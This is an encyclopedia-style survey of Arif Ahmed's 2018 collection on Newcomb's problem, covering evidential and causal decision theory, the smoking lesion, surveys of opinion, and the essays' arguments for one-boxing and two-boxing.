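# Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed (2018): the essays and the debate over one box or two

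## The puzzle, the two theories and the book

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose between options. Philosophers have argued about it since 1969 because two rules of choice that both look obvious give opposite answers, as do the two leading theories of rational choice. *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), edited by Arif Ahmed, collects essays on the puzzle by ten philosophers and a political scientist.

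You have two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record predicted which you would do. If the predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know all of this, and nothing you do now will change what is in the box.

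| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The first principle is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is if you perform the act. The second, dominance, is to choose one act over another if it does better whatever the world is like. Almost everyone who accepts that the predictor is reliable expects to leave with more money by one-boxing, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table.

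### Two ways to value an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the news they would bring. Suppose you learned that you were about to one-box; how well off would you then expect to be? Ask the same about two-boxing, and choose the act with the better answer. Formally, for an act A and the possible states of the world S:

EDT value of A = Σ Pr(S | A) × V(S & A)

Here Pr(S | A) is the probability you give to S on the supposition that you do A, and V(S & A) is the value to you of S and A together. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what you expect them to bring about:

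CDT value of A = Σ Pr(S) × V(S & A)

The states in this second formula must be ones that your act cannot affect. The only other change is that Pr(S) replaces Pr(S | A), so evidence that the act provides about the state no longer affects the result. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's earlier book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the choice between the theories as one between good effects and good news. The two usually go together, but Huttegger notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that they conflict whenever a person's causal and evidential beliefs differ.

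Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and let each dollar be worth as much to you as the last. EDT then gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For CDT, write p for the probability you give, before choosing, to the million's being there:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

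Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. Defenders of CDT therefore don't need to know p or do the sum. They can argue directly from the table that two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state of the world that the choice cannot affect.

EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth r × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when r is greater than 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a 2019 review of the book, Gallow retells the story with a predictor who is right only 60% of the time. At that rate, with the payoffs above, EDT values one box at $600,000 and both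 at $401,000. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on the near-infallible predictor of the usual telling.

(Overall accuracy is not quite the right measure, though. If the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability r₁ and about two-boxers with probability r₂, one-boxing wins under EDT when r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1.001. Someone who predicts one-boxing for everybody is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The sum is 1, your choice carries no news, and EDT joins CDT in taking both boxes.)

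CDT depends heavily on the clause about states that the act cannot affect. If you instead divide the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither dominates. Putting 0.99 and 0.01 into the CDT formula for these two states then gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT. Causal decision theorists reject this division because the prediction already exists and your choice settles whether it is right. EDT gives the same figures on either division. CDT therefore needs a prior account of what you can influence, and some of the book's essays challenge it on this point.

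### The smoking lesion

Someone who considered only Newcomb's problem might adopt EDT because it leads to the million. The standard example used against EDT is the smoking lesion. Imagine that smoking does not cause cancer, but some people are born with a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them likely to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often. If you would enjoy smoking, should you abstain because of the statistics?

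Most people answer that you should not abstain. Either you have the lesion or you don't, and abstaining only deprives you of the pleasure of smoking. CDT gives the same answer. On a plain application of EDT, you should abstain, because smoking would be bad news about your health.

The resemblance to Newcomb's problem is exact if smoking is worth 1,000 to you, avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000, and the lesion always leads to cancer and is its only cause.

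| | You have no lesion | You have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| You smoke | 1,000 | −999,000 |

Each entry is a million less than the matching entry in the first table. If 99% of smokers have the lesion and 99% of abstainers lack it, the EDT values are −10,000 for abstaining and −989,000 for smoking. These differ by 979,000, as do $990,000 and $11,000. Smoking causally dominates abstaining by 1,000, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

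Many people nonetheless want to one-box and to smoke, and neither formula, applied straightforwardly, supports both choices. Evidentialists can cite the first intuition against CDT, and causalists can cite the second against EDT, but each side must then explain away the other intuition. This is largely why appeals to intuition have not settled the dispute.

Evidentialists have a reply about the lesion, the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in 1982. The lesion presumably works by giving people a desire to smoke. If you notice the desire, you already have that evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. Pr(lesion | smoke) then equals Pr(lesion | abstain), and EDT permits you to smoke. Nozick had run into the same difficulty in 1969 with his own case of an inherited tendency towards academic life, in which preferring such a life ought to be as strong a symptom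 of the tendency as choosing it.

If introspection can screen off the lesion, as this reply claims, perhaps it can also screen off the predictor, and then EDT recommends two boxes as well. To keep one-boxing, an evidentialist has to hold that the prediction tracks the final decision more closely than any desire you could notice beforehand does. This is easy to stipulate in a thought experiment but harder to believe of a real case. Functional decision theory, a later proposal, instead distinguishes the two cases on the grounds that a predictor, unlike a lesion, may run a model of your reasoning.

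### How opinion divides

Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, with each half "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in Spencer's review, also titled *Newcomb's Problem*). David Bourget and David Chalmers put the question to professional philosophers in 2009 and published the results in 2014. Spencer reports that roughly 55% of respondents took a side, and that of these about 40% were one-boxers and 60% two-boxers.

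The 2020 survey covered a wider population. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show 31% accepting or leaning towards one box, 39% towards two and 31% giving some other answer, among 1,071 respondents. (A few endorsed more than one option.) Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. Among those who took a side, about 44% favoured one box and 56% two. This is not evidence of a drift towards one-boxing, because the two surveys sampled different groups, and the shares hardly changed among comparable departments. Two-boxing was much more popular among specialists, with 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020 favouring two boxes and 21% one. Perhaps they understand the dominance argument better, or perhaps people who are persuaded by it are more likely to take up decision theory. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

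Among non-philosophers, the share who choose one box varies widely from one sample to another. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier evidence: 483 of 652 readers who wrote in to *Scientific American* in 1974 chose one box, as did 17 of 19 subjects in a 1979 experiment and 65% of 40 subjects in 1992. The paper adds two experiments. In the first, 84 of 99 participants one-boxed, but in the second, 61 of 92 two-boxed. The researchers had made three small changes for the second experiment. They added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine gathers its information before the show, recruited on a different platform, and checked participants' understanding with four questions instead of two, so that people had to think about the outcomes in which the machine errs. They suspect that the questions account for most of the difference.

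For both samples, the researchers excluded more than two thirds of the people they had recruited, who were mostly American online workers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The swing is still large enough to weaken appeals to "what people naturally think" on either side. Another result is awkward for CDT in particular. Causal decision theorists often say that a two-boxer takes both boxes but would rather learn that they had one-boxed. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed.

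### The book

Cambridge University Press published Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem* in 2018 in its series Classic Philosophical Arguments, which also includes volumes on the prisoner's dilemma and Pascal's wager. The publisher describes it as the first collection on the subject since 1985. The summaries below are based on reviews by Spencer and Gallow, except the summary of Grafstein's chapter, which is based only on Spencer's.

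| Author | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| José Luis Bermúdez | Can an ideal agent face a Newcomb problem? | No; with full information, EDT and CDT agree |
| Chrisoula Andreou | Can it be rational to choose what you know to be your worst option? | Explores the question through related puzzles about intention and restraint |
| Arif Ahmed | Does the wealth of one-boxers support one-boxing (the "why ain'cha rich?" argument)? | Yes, even after controlling for opportunity, properly understood |
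| Melissa Fusco | Do the theories treat past and future differently? | Both do, and the causalist's bias is defensible |
| Robert Grafstein | Do Newcomb problems matter to social science? | Yes; they are common |
| Preston Greene | How should we judge decision theories? | By how well their users fare, which favours one-boxing |
| James M. Joyce | Do unstable problems refute CDT? | No, provided that deliberation first reaches equilibrium |
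| Huw Price and Yang Liu | Does one-boxing cause the million to be there? | On a subjective view of causation, yes; on an objective view, why causation should govern choice is a mystery |
| Robert Stalnaker | What can game theory teach decision theorists? | Its causal structure sheds light on unstable problems |
| Reuben Stern | How should a causal graph represent the choice? | The verdict depends on whether the choice is predictable or an intervention from outside |

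The contributors do not all mean the same thing by "Newcomb's problem". Bermúdez reserves the name for cases in which EDT and CDT disagree. Joyce sets five conditions, one of which ties each act to an earlier state of your brain. Price and Liu allow that your choice may cause the prediction. On that reading EDT and CDT agree, so the case would not count as a Newcomb problem for Bermúdez or Joyce. Gallow warns that these differences will perplex newcomers, and attributes them partly to the fact that Joyce is looking for the right theory of choice, while Price and Liu are investigating the nature of causation.

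The definitions matter most for the claim that ordinary people face the problem. Gallow gives the example of a voter whose voting is evidence that like-minded people are voting too, although one vote will almost certainly change nothing. Another example is the Calvinist, for whom resisting temptation is a sign of having already been chosen for salvation. Bermúdez accepts that people make such choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems, since someone who has gathered all the readily available information learns nothing further from the act.

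Both reviewers praised the book. Spencer thought that almost all the essays advanced their debates, and recommended the book to social scientists and psychologists as well as philosophers, with Ahmed's introduction to bring beginners up to speed. Gallow called it a "must-read" for anyone interested in its topics. Neither reviewer was a complete outsider, since Ahmed's acknowledgments thank Spencer for hospitality at MIT, and Gallow thanks Joyce and Stern for comments on the review. Both still disagreed with particular chapters. Spencer was unconvinced by Ahmed's account of opportunity, and Gallow, a self-described "lapsed causal decision theorist", wanted to be persuaded by Joyce's defence of CDT but was not.

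## The case for taking one box

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Evidentialists taunt causalists with the question: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, replied in a 1981 paper titled "Why Ain'cha Rich?"

### Why ain'cha rich?

One version of the argument appeals to expected returns. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), sets it out for a predictor who is right 90% of the time:

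1. One-boxing has the higher expected return, $900,000 against $101,000.
2. An option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return.
3. So one-boxing is the only rational option.

The trouble is premise 2. "Expected return" here is EDT's formula under another name, so a causalist has no reason to accept it. Wells, who rejects EDT, offers evidentialists a better version:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT end up richer on average than people who follow CDT.
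2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice about the problem and CDT does not.
3. So EDT gives rational advice about the problem and CDT does not.

Nobody disputes the new premise 1, which follows from the predictor's reliability. But causalists have a rival explanation, which is that one-boxers had better opportunities. Wells illustrates this with a game in which an observer looks at your eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if they seem to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and grows rich, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue's wealth is no evidence of good judgement, since Blue gives up $1,000 each time. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, rewarding people for that property is just like rewarding them for blue eyes.

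The causalist can then compare people whose opaque boxes hold the same amount. With a 99% accurate predictor, 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers would typically fare like this:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| The million is in the opaque box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |
| Average over everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |

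Two-boxers are $1,000 richer in each of the first two rows, but one-boxers are much richer in the last row. Statisticians call this sort of reversal Simpson's paradox. You can't determine from the figures which rows to compare.

### Which opportunities count?

In his chapter, Ahmed agrees that a fair comparison must hold opportunities fixed, but disputes what counts as an opportunity. Spencer quotes Ahmed's two definitions. You have a C-opportunity to get a prize if you get it because of what you do now, or if acting otherwise would have got it for you or given you a non-negligible chance of it. A proposition is an E-opportunity for you if your confidence in it depends on what you currently intend to do.

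People with full boxes have a C-opportunity to get the million and people with empty boxes do not, so sorting by C-opportunities gives the first two rows of the table. But while you are deciding, you don't know which of those rows you are in. You are 99% confident of getting the million if you intend to one-box, and 1% confident if you intend to two-box. Everyone else who faces the problem is in the same position, so sorting by E-opportunities puts them all in a single group. The relevant comparison is therefore the bottom row, where one-boxers do better.

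This also gives Ahmed a way to separate Newcomb's problem from the game about eye colour, although the definition needs tightening. Because the observer occasionally errs, even Green's confidence in getting exactly $1,000,000 depends a little on her intention. She has a small chance of it if she one-boxes and none if she two-boxes. Blue and Green differ in how confident each would be given the same intention. If both intend to one-box, Blue is nearly certain of getting the million and Green is nearly certain of getting nothing. Players in Newcomb's problem don't differ in this way. As Wells points out, EDT itself recommends two-boxing in the eye-colour game, because the players already know their own eye colour.

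Spencer objects that you could improve people's E-opportunities by deluding them. If you convinced poor Americans that hard work would make them rich, their confidence in becoming rich would depend on whether they intended to work hard, even if they had no real chance. An evidentialist could answer by counting only confidence that fits the evidence, as the confidence of Newcomb's players does. But that wouldn't address Spencer's other objection, that someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 seems to have a better opportunity than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, whatever either of them believes.

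Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to argue for one-boxing without using E-opportunities. He starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the free will debate in 1969. Black wants Jones to vote a certain way and will intervene if Jones is about to do anything else, but Jones votes that way unprompted and Black never acts. Many philosophers agree that Jones could not have voted otherwise. Ahmed changes the example in stages until Jones is choosing between button O, which pays $1,000, and button M, which by itself pays nothing. A chip in Jones's brain can detect a pattern that always occurs shortly before anyone decides to press M. If it detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Pressing M is now one-boxing and pressing O is two-boxing.

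Suppose Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, so he can't blame his smaller payoff on a lack of opportunity. Jones had an opportunity to press M, because nobody was interfering with his choice. He had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black stood ready to prevent that, just as Black stood ready to prevent the wrong vote. A two-boxer can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the usual reading of Frankfurt's example. Or the two-boxer can say that, without the pattern in his brain, Jones had no opportunity to press M at all, but then it is hard to see how two-boxers ever have the opportunity to one-box.

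### Wells's coin toss

Wells accepts that wealth is a guide to rationality when opportunities are equal. He describes a game in which, he argues, opportunities are equal and followers of EDT lose. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. After the toss, a predictor who has foreseen your choice sets a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and you will take the box for free, and off if it contains the invoice and you will pay. Otherwise, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on or off. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

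With a perfect predictor, the EDT values at each point are:

| | Take the box for free | Pay $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see the light | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| The light is on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| The light is off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

Paying for the box when the light is on is a sure sign that it holds the cheque, and taking it for free when the light is off is a sure sign that it holds the invoice. An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever the light shows. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist, who faces the same odds on the first coin toss, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

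The evidentialist would be as rich as the causalist if she could commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit herself in advance either and still does better. The example also fits a wider pattern. If Newcomb's players could look inside the opaque box for free, an evidentialist facing the 90% predictor would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she knows that she would two-box after looking. It is strange to pay so much to avoid free information, but she would still end up richer than the causalist, so Wells doesn't use this case to turn the taunt against evidentialists.

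In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, his reply to Wells, Ahmed denies that the coin toss yields any decision problem in which evidentialists do worse with equal opportunities. He finds four possible problems in the example, and in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though typically with better opportunities. In the second row of the table, for example, people who see the light on and pay average $3,000, while those who don't pay average $2,667, because the payers' boxes hold the cheque more often. Ahmed offers a separate case in which causalists end up poorer with the same opportunities. Much depends on whether one compares whole sequences of choices, as Wells does, or each choice by itself.

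In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) doubt that either side can win by asking the other "why ain't you richer?" Causalists can ask one-boxers this too, since every one-boxer left $1,000 behind. Each side then explains its losses by saying that the game rewards irrationality. For Bourne and Caddick Bourne, missing out makes a chooser look absurd but doesn't make the choice irrational. The dispute over opportunities partly supports this view, because anyone who picks C-opportunities or E-opportunities has already decided whether causal influence is what matters.

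### Does one-boxing cause the million to be there?

Price and Liu (2018) challenge that decision in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*. They begin with a 1954 example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Suppose that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. You keep this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the letter would not be a bill, even though somebody posted it yesterday.

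Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying the word. Keeping quiet saves you tuppence whether or not there is a bill in the envelope, so a causalist who thinks you can't influence the past will keep quiet and go on getting bills.

In 1954 Dummett called the link between saying "Click!" and the envelope not containing a bill "quasi-causal", because he held that a cause cannot come after its effect. By 1964 he was willing to talk of backwards causation. If saying "Click!" causes the envelope not to contain a bill, CDT recommends paying the tuppence to say it. Likewise, if one-boxing causes the million to be in the box, CDT recommends one-boxing. CDT's advice therefore depends on what counts as a cause, and the two sides need some way to settle that.

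Price and Liu start with a question modelled on the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is it rational to do A to get B because A causes B? Or does A count as a cause of B because doing A is a rational way to get B? They call the first view objectivism and the second subjectivism, and argue that a two-boxer faces a problem on either view.

An objectivist decides what causes what by a test that doesn't mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. On this view, one-boxing does not cause the million to be there, and two-boxing causally dominates. But if saying "Click!" reliably goes with not getting bills, why should someone who wants fewer bills care about that rule? Price and Liu argue that another test wouldn't help, since one can always imagine a reliable correlation that fails the test and still looks worth exploiting.

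For a subjectivist, you have to know whether one-boxing is a rational way to get the million before you can say whether it causes the million to be there. You can't use CDT to decide whether it's rational, because applying CDT requires the causal facts first. The natural standard left is the evidentialist's, and by that standard one-boxing is rational. One-boxing then counts as causing the million to be there, so CDT and EDT agree.

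A two-boxer may object that if the one-boxer had taken both boxes, she would have had another $1,000. Dummett imagined the one-boxer replying that if the two-boxer had opened only one box, the predictor would have filled it. Price and Liu think this is the right answer. The two sides disagree about what would have happened as much as they disagree about what causes what, so appealing to what would have happened brings back the same dilemma.

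They don't want every correlation to count as a useful strategy, so they need to deal with the smoking lesion. Their imaginary evidentialist asks who would do better in the long run. People who quit smoking to avoid cancer would have the lesion as often as smokers do, because that reason for quitting has nothing to do with the lesion. They would get just as much cancer and less pleasure, so she smokes. In Newcomb's problem, both sides agree that one-boxers get rich, so she takes one box. Many people want this pair of choices, but it depends on the lesion not also influencing how people reason about quitting.

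Price and Liu also compare causation with chance. Normally, if you know a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident of heads, but not if a reliable crystal ball shows it landing tails. Lewis treated this as an exception to the rule linking chance and confidence, while the philosopher Ned Hall said that the chance itself must be unusual. Neither would take an even bet on heads. Price and Liu think a two-boxer is like someone who takes the bet because the coin is fair. The comparison is imperfect because the crystal ball shows you how the coin lands before you bet, whereas in Newcomb's problem your only news about the box comes from your own choice.

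Drawing on his work with Wells, Spencer suggests how objectivists could explain why causation matters. Suppose that rationality consists in maximising the expected *actual value* of what you do, where an option's actual value is the value that would result if you took it. You know that two-boxing would leave you $1,000 better off whatever is in the opaque box. So you know that its actual value is higher, and your expectation of its actual value must be higher too. On this account, causation matters only because it determines what would result from each option.

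Spencer leaves open whether this causal account of actual value is defensible. He adds, citing results by Lewis, that the aim of maximising expected actual value is incompatible with EDT even without this account. His reply gives the objectivist an answer to "why care about causes?" But Price and Liu can ask the same question about "would result" that they asked about "cause", so the reply persuades only those who already accept the two-boxer's account of what would have happened.

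### What non-philosophers may be assuming

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024), by Preston Greene (who also wrote a chapter of Ahmed's book), Latham and colleagues, reports two experiments. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine with 2 million correct predictions and no errors has already put $1,000,000 in their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. Refusing is one-boxing, which most participants chose in the first experiment but not in the second. To explain the difference, the paper suggests that ordinary one-boxers may be treating their choice as a cause without noticing.

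They suspect that people tacitly treat very strongly correlated things as causally connected, and that asking about the machine's possible errors stops them from doing this. On their account, more people take both boxes when a study rules out backward causation more firmly. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the second experiment changed several things at once, and its stricter comprehension check may have selected a different sort of participant.

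The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had already told their subjects in 1992 that a computer program made the predictions from a database, and 65% still took one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disputes that this was a genuine Newcomb problem. No such program existed, only about a dollar was at stake, and the program was said to be 92% accurate for one-boxers but 83% accurate for two-boxers. The unequal accuracy matters little, since EDT would still clearly favour one box. The tiny stakes matter more, because people may have cared about something other than the money.

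If Greene and colleagues are right, the popularity of one-boxing is poor evidence for EDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing to people who think their choice affects the money. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued that they needn't be confident that it does. With the usual payoffs, they need only assign a probability of just over 0.1% to their choice determining what is in the box.

The experiments don't show ordinary two-boxers reasoning like causal decision theorists either. In both experiments, most two-boxers (9 of 15 in the first) preferred to learn that they had two-boxed, although learning that they had one-boxed would have been much better news. Perhaps they don't separate good news from good choices, or perhaps they wanted their answer to match the choice they had just made. To test whether two-boxers care less about the past in general, the researchers also asked people whether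 they would rather have pains behind them and pleasures ahead. Neither experiment showed a link between this preference and two-boxing.

### Voting and economic policy

Robert Grafstein, the political scientist among the contributors, called his chapter "Newcomb's Problem is Everyone's Problem". In the University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, he describes voting as the most notable of many real cases of the problem. As in Gallow's example, your vote is evidence that like-minded people are voting too, so your candidate is more likely to win.

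The value of a vote can differ greatly between CDT and EDT. Suppose that victory is worth $10,000 to you, voting takes time you value at $5, and your vote has a one in ten million chance of being decisive. The vote is then worth a tenth of a cent under CDT, but $100 under EDT if deciding to vote makes you one percentage point more confident of victory.

Spencer mentions monetary policy as another candidate. Before the central bank acts, the public predicts whether it will let inflation rise and sets wages accordingly. Whatever the public expects, the bank can raise employment a little by allowing more inflation. But if the public is good at predicting the bank, a bank that always does this ends up with higher inflation and no gain in employment. Holding prices steady corresponds to one-boxing.

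Whether such cases are real Newcomb problems depends on how much evidence the act itself provides. According to notes on Grafstein's earlier work at adambrown.info, your wish to vote is evidence about people like you, but if you would rather stay at home, forcing yourself to vote gives you no reason to expect that others will force themselves too. (The notes cite a 1984 study by George Quattrone and Tversky as evidence that people do think this way.) *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, a page on the Alignment Forum, adds that you already know a good deal about turnout from past elections and from friends, so your own vote reveals less. With the figures above, EDT recommends voting only if the decision still raises your confidence in victory by more than a twentieth of a percentage point.

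## The case for taking both boxes

The dominance argument for two-boxing works no matter how likely it is that the opaque box contains the million. But in many other choices, CDT's advice depends on what you believe about a prediction, and critics have found cases of this sort in which the advice looks terrible. A two-boxer who relies on CDT has to answer these cases. James Joyce, the volume's main defender of CDT, responds, in Spencer's summary, that rationality requires you to reach a kind of psychological equilibrium before you act, and that CDT never gives bad advice to someone who has reached it.

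### Deliberating until your beliefs settle

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. Death tells you he has an appointment with you tomorrow. He filled in his appointment book weeks ago from very reliable predictions. It names either Damascus or Aleppo, and you will die if you are in the city it names. If you think the book names Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. But deciding to go to Aleppo is evidence that the book names Aleppo, and then CDT recommends Damascus. The problem is unstable because leaning towards either city is evidence that the other is safer.

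Joyce and several other causalists treat deliberation as a process. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes it in four steps:

1. Work out the causal expected utility of each option from your current beliefs.
2. Become more confident that you will take the option that looks best.
3. Revise your beliefs about the prediction to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

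In the story of Death, the process stops when you think the book is as likely to name one city as the other. Both options then look equally good, so you have no reason to become more confident that you will choose either one. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Newcomb's problem has no such back-and-forth. As you become more confident that you will two-box, you also become more confident that the opaque box is empty, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more.

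Deliberation makes more difference in an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He wants them gone, but he doesn't want to die, and he thinks only a psychopath would press it. In Solomon's version, success is worth 100 to Paul, dying −1,000 and not pressing 0. If Paul starts out 95% sure that he isn't a psychopath, pressing is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so CDT recommends it. But as he becomes inclined to press, he becomes less sure that he isn't a psychopath. Suppose he would be 90% confident of being one given that he pressed, and 5% given that he didn't. His beliefs then settle when he is about 9% confident that he is a psychopath and about 5% confident that he will press.

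Armendt responds to a similar example by saying that Egan takes the advice CDT gives before deliberation and applies it after the chooser's beliefs have changed. This is only a partial answer, because pressing and not pressing are tied at equilibrium, so Joyce's theory still permits Paul to press.

### Two vials and a coin

Gallow tests Joyce's view on a milder variant of the story of Death. You must drink from one of two vials, one holding water and the other a lethal poison. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has put the poison in whichever vial she expected you to choose. For a small fee, you can toss a coin to choose the vial instead. The predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, and if she expected you to use it, she tossed her own coin to decide where to put the poison.

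| | Chance of survival, by EDT | Chance of survival, by CDT at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Left vial | 40% | 50% |
| Right vial | 40% | 50% |
| Coin, for a fee | 50% | 50% |

EDT recommends the coin if the fee is worth less to you than a 10-point rise in your chance of survival, but CDT never recommends it, however small the fee. If p is your probability that the poison is on the left, then according to CDT your chance of survival is p with the right-hand vial and 1 − p with the left-hand one. At least one vial therefore always gives you a chance of 50% or better, and the coin never gives you more than 50%. At equilibrium, where p is 50%, the vials are tied and both beat the coin by the amount of the fee.

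The tie creates a practical difficulty for a causalist. If you start to choose the left vial, you get evidence that the poison is on the left, so the right vial looks better and you have to think again. Joyce's solution is that you "pick", which in his technical sense means selecting one of several equally good options by a process that ignores differences in utility. He calls this process "inherently arational". You have already finished reasoning when you pick, so you don't reconsider if you find yourself leaning towards the left vial.

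Joyce also tries to explain why the coin seems so attractive. You can choose left, right or the coin. He suggests that we confuse this with a choice between using the coin now and picking a vial later. In that two-option choice, CDT does recommend paying for the coin, because causalists treat their own future acts like any other event and take their correlations into account. A later pick has a 60% chance of ending in poison, and paying now avoids that pick.

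Gallow finds this defence compelling but can't see why the two cases should differ. In both, picking is correlated with the poison, and it still lies in the future while you are reasoning, because you pick only after you have finished. According to CDT, you may pick, but if you had the option of putting yourself in a position to pick, you should avoid it "like the plague".

Causalists can't easily dismiss the objection, because it also works in causal terms. Suppose 1,000 people each pick a vial and 600 of them die. If a coin had chosen for each person and the vials were unchanged, about 300 of the 600 would have lived and about 200 of the 400 survivors would have died, so about 100 fewer people would have died overall. The same test favours CDT in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers would have gained $1,000 by taking both boxes with the contents unchanged.

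A causalist can reply that nobody knew in advance which vial they would pick, and that each vial, taken by itself, looked as good as the coin. Solomon makes a similar point about Ahmed's version of the case, in which Death is the predictor and you can toss a coin to decide where to go. Solomon says the coin is as likely to raise your chance of dying from 0 to 50% as to lower it from 100% to 50%. That is true when you are evenly divided between the cities, but it leaves out the fact that the city you pick is wrong more often than not.

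Picks may also be unpredictable. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu argues that even a perfect simulation of your reasoning would show only that your options are tied. If picks are unpredictable, they are as safe as the coin, and an agent who follows EDT won't pay for the coin either. But a predictor who is right only 60% of the time needs only a weak regularity, such as a habit of reaching for the vial on the right. Lu's doubt therefore weakens the Death cases more than the vial case.

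### Frustrating Boxes

Spencer thinks causalists face a harder case. You can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. One box contains $100 and the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $100 in B if she expected you to take A, and in A if she expected you to take B. If she expected you to take the envelope, she tossed a coin to choose the box.

CDT always assigns the two boxes values that add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. At equilibrium both are worth $50, and the envelope is the only option CDT rules out. Yet people who take the envelope always get $40, while people who take a box almost always get nothing. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and her errors are split evenly between the other two predictions, people who take a box get $7.50 on average.

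In Newcomb's problem, causalists can answer "why ain'cha rich?" by saying that one-boxers had better opportunities. They can't say that here. Every player faces $40, a full box and an empty box, and every player could have had the $100. Spencer concludes that the players' C-opportunities and E-opportunities are both equal. (In the original version, which Spencer and Wells published in 2019, each box held $50 if the predictor expected you to take the envelope, so envelope-takers did not face quite the same options as the others.)

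Solomon replies that the envelope attracts us because we dislike risk. Lara Buchak's theory of choice allows for this by giving less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. One simple version squares that chance, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth only 0.25 × $100 = $25. A causalist who thinks this way will prefer the envelope at even odds. Causalists who consider such caution irrational can treat the envelope's attraction as the same mistake. Either way, Solomon argues, the case raises no new problem for CDT.

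This explains the intuition better than it answers the argument from wealth. Envelope-takers do better on average, and a person can prefer a higher average without disliking risk. The explanation also depends on the amounts. If the envelope held $20, the same cautious causalist would take a box worth $25, although box-takers would still average $7.50. Solomon replies that such averages rely on the conditional probabilities that causalists reject. Caution also makes no difference in Ahmed's case, because the coin is as risky as either city. Solomon therefore disagrees with Joyce, who treats the two cases as equivalent.

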